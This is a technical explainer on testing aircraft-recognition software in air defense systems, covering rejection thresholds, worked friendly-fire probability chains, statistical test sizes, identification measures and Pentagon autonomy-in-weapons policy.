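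A lower rejection rate would reduce the load but produce more wrong type labels. It is better to request a check only when the rejection leaves the track's identity undetermined. If nine out of ten friendly aircraft and airliners answer IFF, and the recognizer rejects those that don't answer no more often than the rest, a 25 percent rejection rate produces about 5 checks an hour instead of 50. The average time until a check is done falls from six minutes to just over one. The other 45 rejections can stay in the type field, where operators can look them up if needed.

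## Testing the rules

The main figure a buyer usually gets for a recognizer is the share of objects it names correctly. That figure poorly predicts how many friendly aircraft a unit will fire on, because the identification rules, the display and the crew all come between the recognizer's output and a launch.

### Following each track to the end

For every test track, the testers should record whose aircraft it really was, what the recognizer reported, which category the display showed and whether the crew fired. Here are five invented tracks:

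| True allegiance | Recognizer output | Displayed category | Did the crew fire? | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Not in library | Friend, by IFF | No | The library, harmlessly |
| Friend | Not in library | Unknown | Yes | The library, then the crew or the firing rule |
| Friend | F-16, correct | Unknown | Yes | The identification rule, which ignored the type |
| Enemy | MiG-29, correct | Neutral, by flight plan | No | The identification rule |
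| Enemy | Airliner | Neutral | No | The recognizer |

The recognizer identifies the type correctly on two of the five tracks, and both of those tracks end badly. Its failure on the first track does no harm. An engineer who saw only the type scores would work on the library, which would not help with the third and fourth tracks.

### A worked chain

Take a campaign with 41,000 friendly sorties, the figure for Iraq in 2003, and some invented error rates:

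| Step | Rate | Weapons free | Weapons tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly aircraft fly | | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| The recognizer rejects them | 5% | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| Nothing else identifies them as friendly | 10% of those | 205 | 205 |
| A crew fires | 30% or 0.1% of those | 62 | 0.2 |

The 0.1 percent under weapons tight covers mistakes and shots that a crew believes are self-defense. An expected value of 0.2 means about one engagement in every five such campaigns. The calculation assumes each sortie has one chance of going wrong. If every aircraft passes three batteries that err independently, the totals roughly triple.

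Because the rates multiply, halving any of them halves the result. The step with the most room to change therefore matters most, and here that is the decision to fire, which differs by a factor of 300 between the two orders. Cutting rejections from 5 to 1 percent would be a major engineering achievement but would still leave 12 engagements under weapons free.

The commander can't simply choose weapons tight, because enemy aircraft can go unidentified too. Suppose 100 enemy aircraft attack during the campaign, the recognizer rejects 60 of them, and nothing else marks 30 of those as hostile. Under weapons tight, practically all 30 get through. If crews on weapons free fire on 80 percent of them and every shot hits, they stop 24. But weapons free also leads to about 61 extra engagements of friendly aircraft, so it is worthwhile only if letting one attacker through is more than about 2.6 times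 as bad as hitting one friend. With 400 attackers, that threshold falls to about 0.6.

The chain also omits definite but wrong identifications, the error that led Patriot to shoot down two friendly jets in 2003. Suppose the recognizer gives 0.1 percent of friendly aircraft an enemy type, 10 percent of those are not identified as friendly by any other source, and crews fire on half of that 10 percent under either order. That adds about two engagements, which is few compared with the 62 under weapons free but ten times the number caused by rejections under weapons tight.

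This affects where to set the rejection threshold. If engineers loosen it, the recognizer rejects fewer aircraft and misnames more of them. The totals from both routes might be:

| Threshold | Weapons free | Weapons tight |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: rejects 5%, gives 0.1% an enemy type | 64 | 2.3 |
| Loose: rejects 1%, gives 0.3% an enemy type | 18 | 6.2 |

On these numbers, the loose threshold is much safer for friendly aircraft under weapons free but nearly three times as dangerous under weapons tight. A test team therefore can't pick the best threshold without knowing which order the unit will be under.

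### When failures come together

The 10 percent in the chain is the share of *rejected* friendly aircraft that have no other identification. The share among all friendly aircraft is easier to measure, so testers may use it instead, but the two are equal only if rejection is unrelated to having no other identification. New drones without IFF would probably link the two, because a recognizer is likely to reject a type it hasn't seen. If 60 percent of the rejected aircraft have no other identification, the chain gives 369 engagements under weapons free and 1.2 under weapons tight.

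Failures can also cluster on particular days. At 41,000 sorties in 30 days, about 1,370 aircraft fly each day, and an ordinary day under weapons free has about two mistaken engagements. If someone loads the wrong IFF keys, and for one day none of the rejected aircraft can be identified in any other way, that day has about 20. The monthly average rises by less than a third, so a report that gives only the average would hide that day's increase. Testers should switch off each source of identification in turn and report the results separately.

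### How many trials a rare error needs

The chain under weapons tight implies that crews fire on 5 friendly aircraft in a million (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.001). Suppose the commander wants a test to show that the true rate is below that.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

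e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = 3.0 and p = 3/n

Setting 3/n equal to 5 in a million gives n = 600,000 sorties, all without a failure. At the rate coalition aircraft flew over Iraq, that would take about 440 days. A whole campaign of 41,000 sorties without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below 73 in a million.

A test that does have failures has to run longer to support the same claim:

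| Failures seen | Upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 5 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 600,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 950,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1,260,000 |

The team has to fix the number of trials in advance, because the bound no longer holds if the team reruns the test until it gets a clean result. Good systems also fail this test often. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in a million, one-fifth of the allowed rate, has a 45 percent chance of at least one failure in 600,000 trials.

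Testing the links separately takes less work. A few thousand flights are enough to measure a 5 percent rejection rate fairly well. The firing decision is the most demanding link to test, since showing that crews fire on fewer than 0.1 percent of rejected, unidentified friends takes 3,000 such decisions without a mistake. If each of the three rates has its own 95 percent bound, the confidence that all three bounds hold may be as low as 85 percent. Keeping the overall confidence at 95 percent raises the 3,000 decisions to about 4,100. At five minutes each, these take about 340 hours of crew time, which is feasible for an army.

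The shortcut works only if the testers measure each link on the aircraft that reach it. They also have to include enemy aircraft in the exercise. If every unknown is a friend, the crews will soon learn never to fire on unknowns, and the measured rate will look misleadingly good.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a team collects 600,000 radar looks from 6,000 flights, 100 looks per flight. Looks at the same aircraft tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of looks per flight and ρ is how strongly they are correlated. With ρ at 0.5, the 600,000 looks count as about 12,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 5 in a million to about 250 in a million.

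### What simulation and recorded tracks can add

Simulation is the only practical way to get hundreds of thousands of trials. It is also the safest way to test unusual combinations, such as two crossing tracks during an IFF outage, and it can include enemy aircraft that are unavailable for test flights.

But a million simulated trials give a tight bound only on the error rate in the simulation. A model that left out interference between neighboring radars would never have produced the false missile track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown, however many times it ran. Simulated rejection rates can be far off too, as they were for the vehicle recognizers that Rainey and colleagues tested. If a simulation gives a rejection rate of 1 percent and the real rate is 25 percent, the chain under weapons free produces 308 engagements instead of 12.

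Recorded tracks contain real noise and traffic. Engineers can replay a month of them through a new library overnight and list every aircraft whose category changed. As early as April 2003, the task force building a joint air picture for the American services produced *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Data Management and Analysis*, on analyzing data from the theater of operations.

It is hard to establish what each track in a recording really was. An aircraft that answered IFF is easy to label afterwards, but its reply would have protected it anyway. The aircraft that matter most are those that the recognizer rejected and nothing else identified. They are also the hardest to label, so a test team may leave them out. The team should instead trace them through squadron logs and civil flight records, and report how many it couldn't resolve.

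A replay also can't show what would have happened if the new software had labeled an aircraft "unknown." The crew might have called the pilot, and the pilot might have answered. Finding out requires live exercises or simulators with real crews. A reasonable approach is to measure rejection rates on recordings, study crew decisions in exercises, and test rare combinations in simulation, then check that the results agree where they overlap.

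### Measures for the shared air picture

The chain counts shots, which are rare, so testers also need measures they can check every day. The best-known American set is in *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), by the SIAP System Engineering Task Force. Some of its measures concern the tracks themselves, such as whether every aircraft has one, and four concern identity. The definitions below are simplified, and a formal test should use the task force's own.

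- Identification completeness is the share of tracked aircraft with an identity other than pending or unknown.
- Identification accuracy is the share of those identities that are correct.
- Identification clarity is the share of tracked aircraft that don't carry conflicting identities.
- Commonality is the share of tracks that look the same to every unit.

Commonality is hard to score when units use different category lists. Masinsin's *The Single Integrated Air Picture* includes a table of these differences in "ID taxonomy." Testers have to decide beforehand whether "suspect" on one display and "unknown" on another count as agreement.

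The program behind these measures has faded. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011), the service's funding for it fell from $12.9 million in fiscal 2010 to $1.8 million in 2011, with none planned for 2012. The measures are still useful, but they need one addition, which is the time each track spends as pending or unknown. Here are two invented systems that each have 200 seconds per track before the last useful moment to launch:

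| Measure | Rejects nearly everything | Rejects sparingly |
|---|---|---|
| Identification completeness | 20% | 90% |
| Identification accuracy | 99% | 97% |
| Identification clarity | 99% | 94% |
| Commonality | 98% | 93% |
| Average time pending or unknown | 170 seconds | 45 seconds |

The system that rejects nearly everything scores better on three of the four older measures. It makes few mistakes because it rarely identifies a track, and units agree about its tracks because they all show "unknown." Its completeness is poor, but completeness alone isn't a sufficient check. If the other system took 190 seconds to identify each track instead of about 28, its completeness at the deadline would still be 90 percent, but its crews would have only ten seconds left to act.

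Testers should time pending and unknown separately, since a long pending time means the checks are slow and a long unknown time means they don't settle the track's identity. They should also split every measure by true allegiance, because overall scores can hide errors on hostile aircraft. Software that instantly labeled every track "assumed friend" would misidentify every hostile aircraft, but it would have no waiting time and perfect completeness, and it would be 99.98 percent accurate if there were 4,000 friendly aircraft for each hostile one.

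### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American policy on testing such systems is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select and engage targets on their own, as well as weapons whose operator selects the target while software helps track and identify it. It therefore covers a recognizer inside a missile battery, but it may not cover one in a surveillance radar, because it excludes systems that aren't weapon systems. The radar's labels can still reach every battery on the data link.

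Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. There is an exemption for operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or mass attacks on the condition that they target objects and not people. Automatic air defense seems to fit that description. The exemption doesn't extend to testing, where several requirements bear on rejection even though none of them mentions it:

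- Testing has to be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. For a recognizer, that should include jamming meant to cause rejections.
- Testers must confirm that the software can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data." The obvious trial is to bring in an unlisted aircraft and time how long it takes to add it to the library.
- After the initial operational test, further changes need testing to show that they haven't weakened critical safety features. A new library or a new threshold is such a change.
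- The service that owns the system must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. An ally's new drone would be a good example.

The directive contains no rule for an "unknown" output and no maximum error rate. The closest provision requires a system to stop or get more input from the operator when it can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A commander could make it one of those limits that the recognizer has named the target, but the directive doesn't require this.

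The directive's definition of minimizing failures addresses the system that rejects everything. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," and the definition explicitly excludes reaching the lowest risk "by never engaging targets." This supports scoring leakers and the time tracks spend as unknown, as well as mistaken shots. The directive gives no number for "acceptable," so someone still has to choose one.

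The 2023 text may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline in early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July, and it isn't clear whether the department has issued it since. A House committee's defense bill for 2027 would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

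### Other test guidance

The directive leaves detailed methods to separate instructions and manuals, and a test team should check those for anything on rejection before writing its own requirement. Those documents may change too. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, made 13 recommendations on military testing and urged the Pentagon to update its policies. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a general principle that systems should be tested throughout their lives, but no public NATO guidance appears to set a test for a recognizer's rejections.

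Practice also lags behind the written requirements. The GAO surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Without monitoring, a unit could miss a rise in its recognizer's rejection rate.

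A buyer can close much of the gap through the contract, which should require the supplier to report wrong rejections and wrong matches at the unit's own threshold, broken down by aircraft type and kind of rejection, and to repeat the measurements after every library update.

Pressure to field equipment quickly makes it important to record where a test result came from. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026 and that the department issued a corrected copy in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must reuse another organization's test results to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. They are also to grant interim approvals when testing points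 to low or manageable risk.

Reuse makes sense for many properties, such as whether an interceptor's warhead is safe to handle, but it makes less sense for rejection rates. Even if two bases face the same enemy drone, the danger to friendly aircraft at each base depends on which ones fly there and whether the library contains them. A recognizer that rejected 5 percent of friendly aircraft at one base could reject 25 percent at the other. The memo allows a service to repeat a safety review when a material change creates new risk, and a different mix of friendly aircraft should count as such a change.
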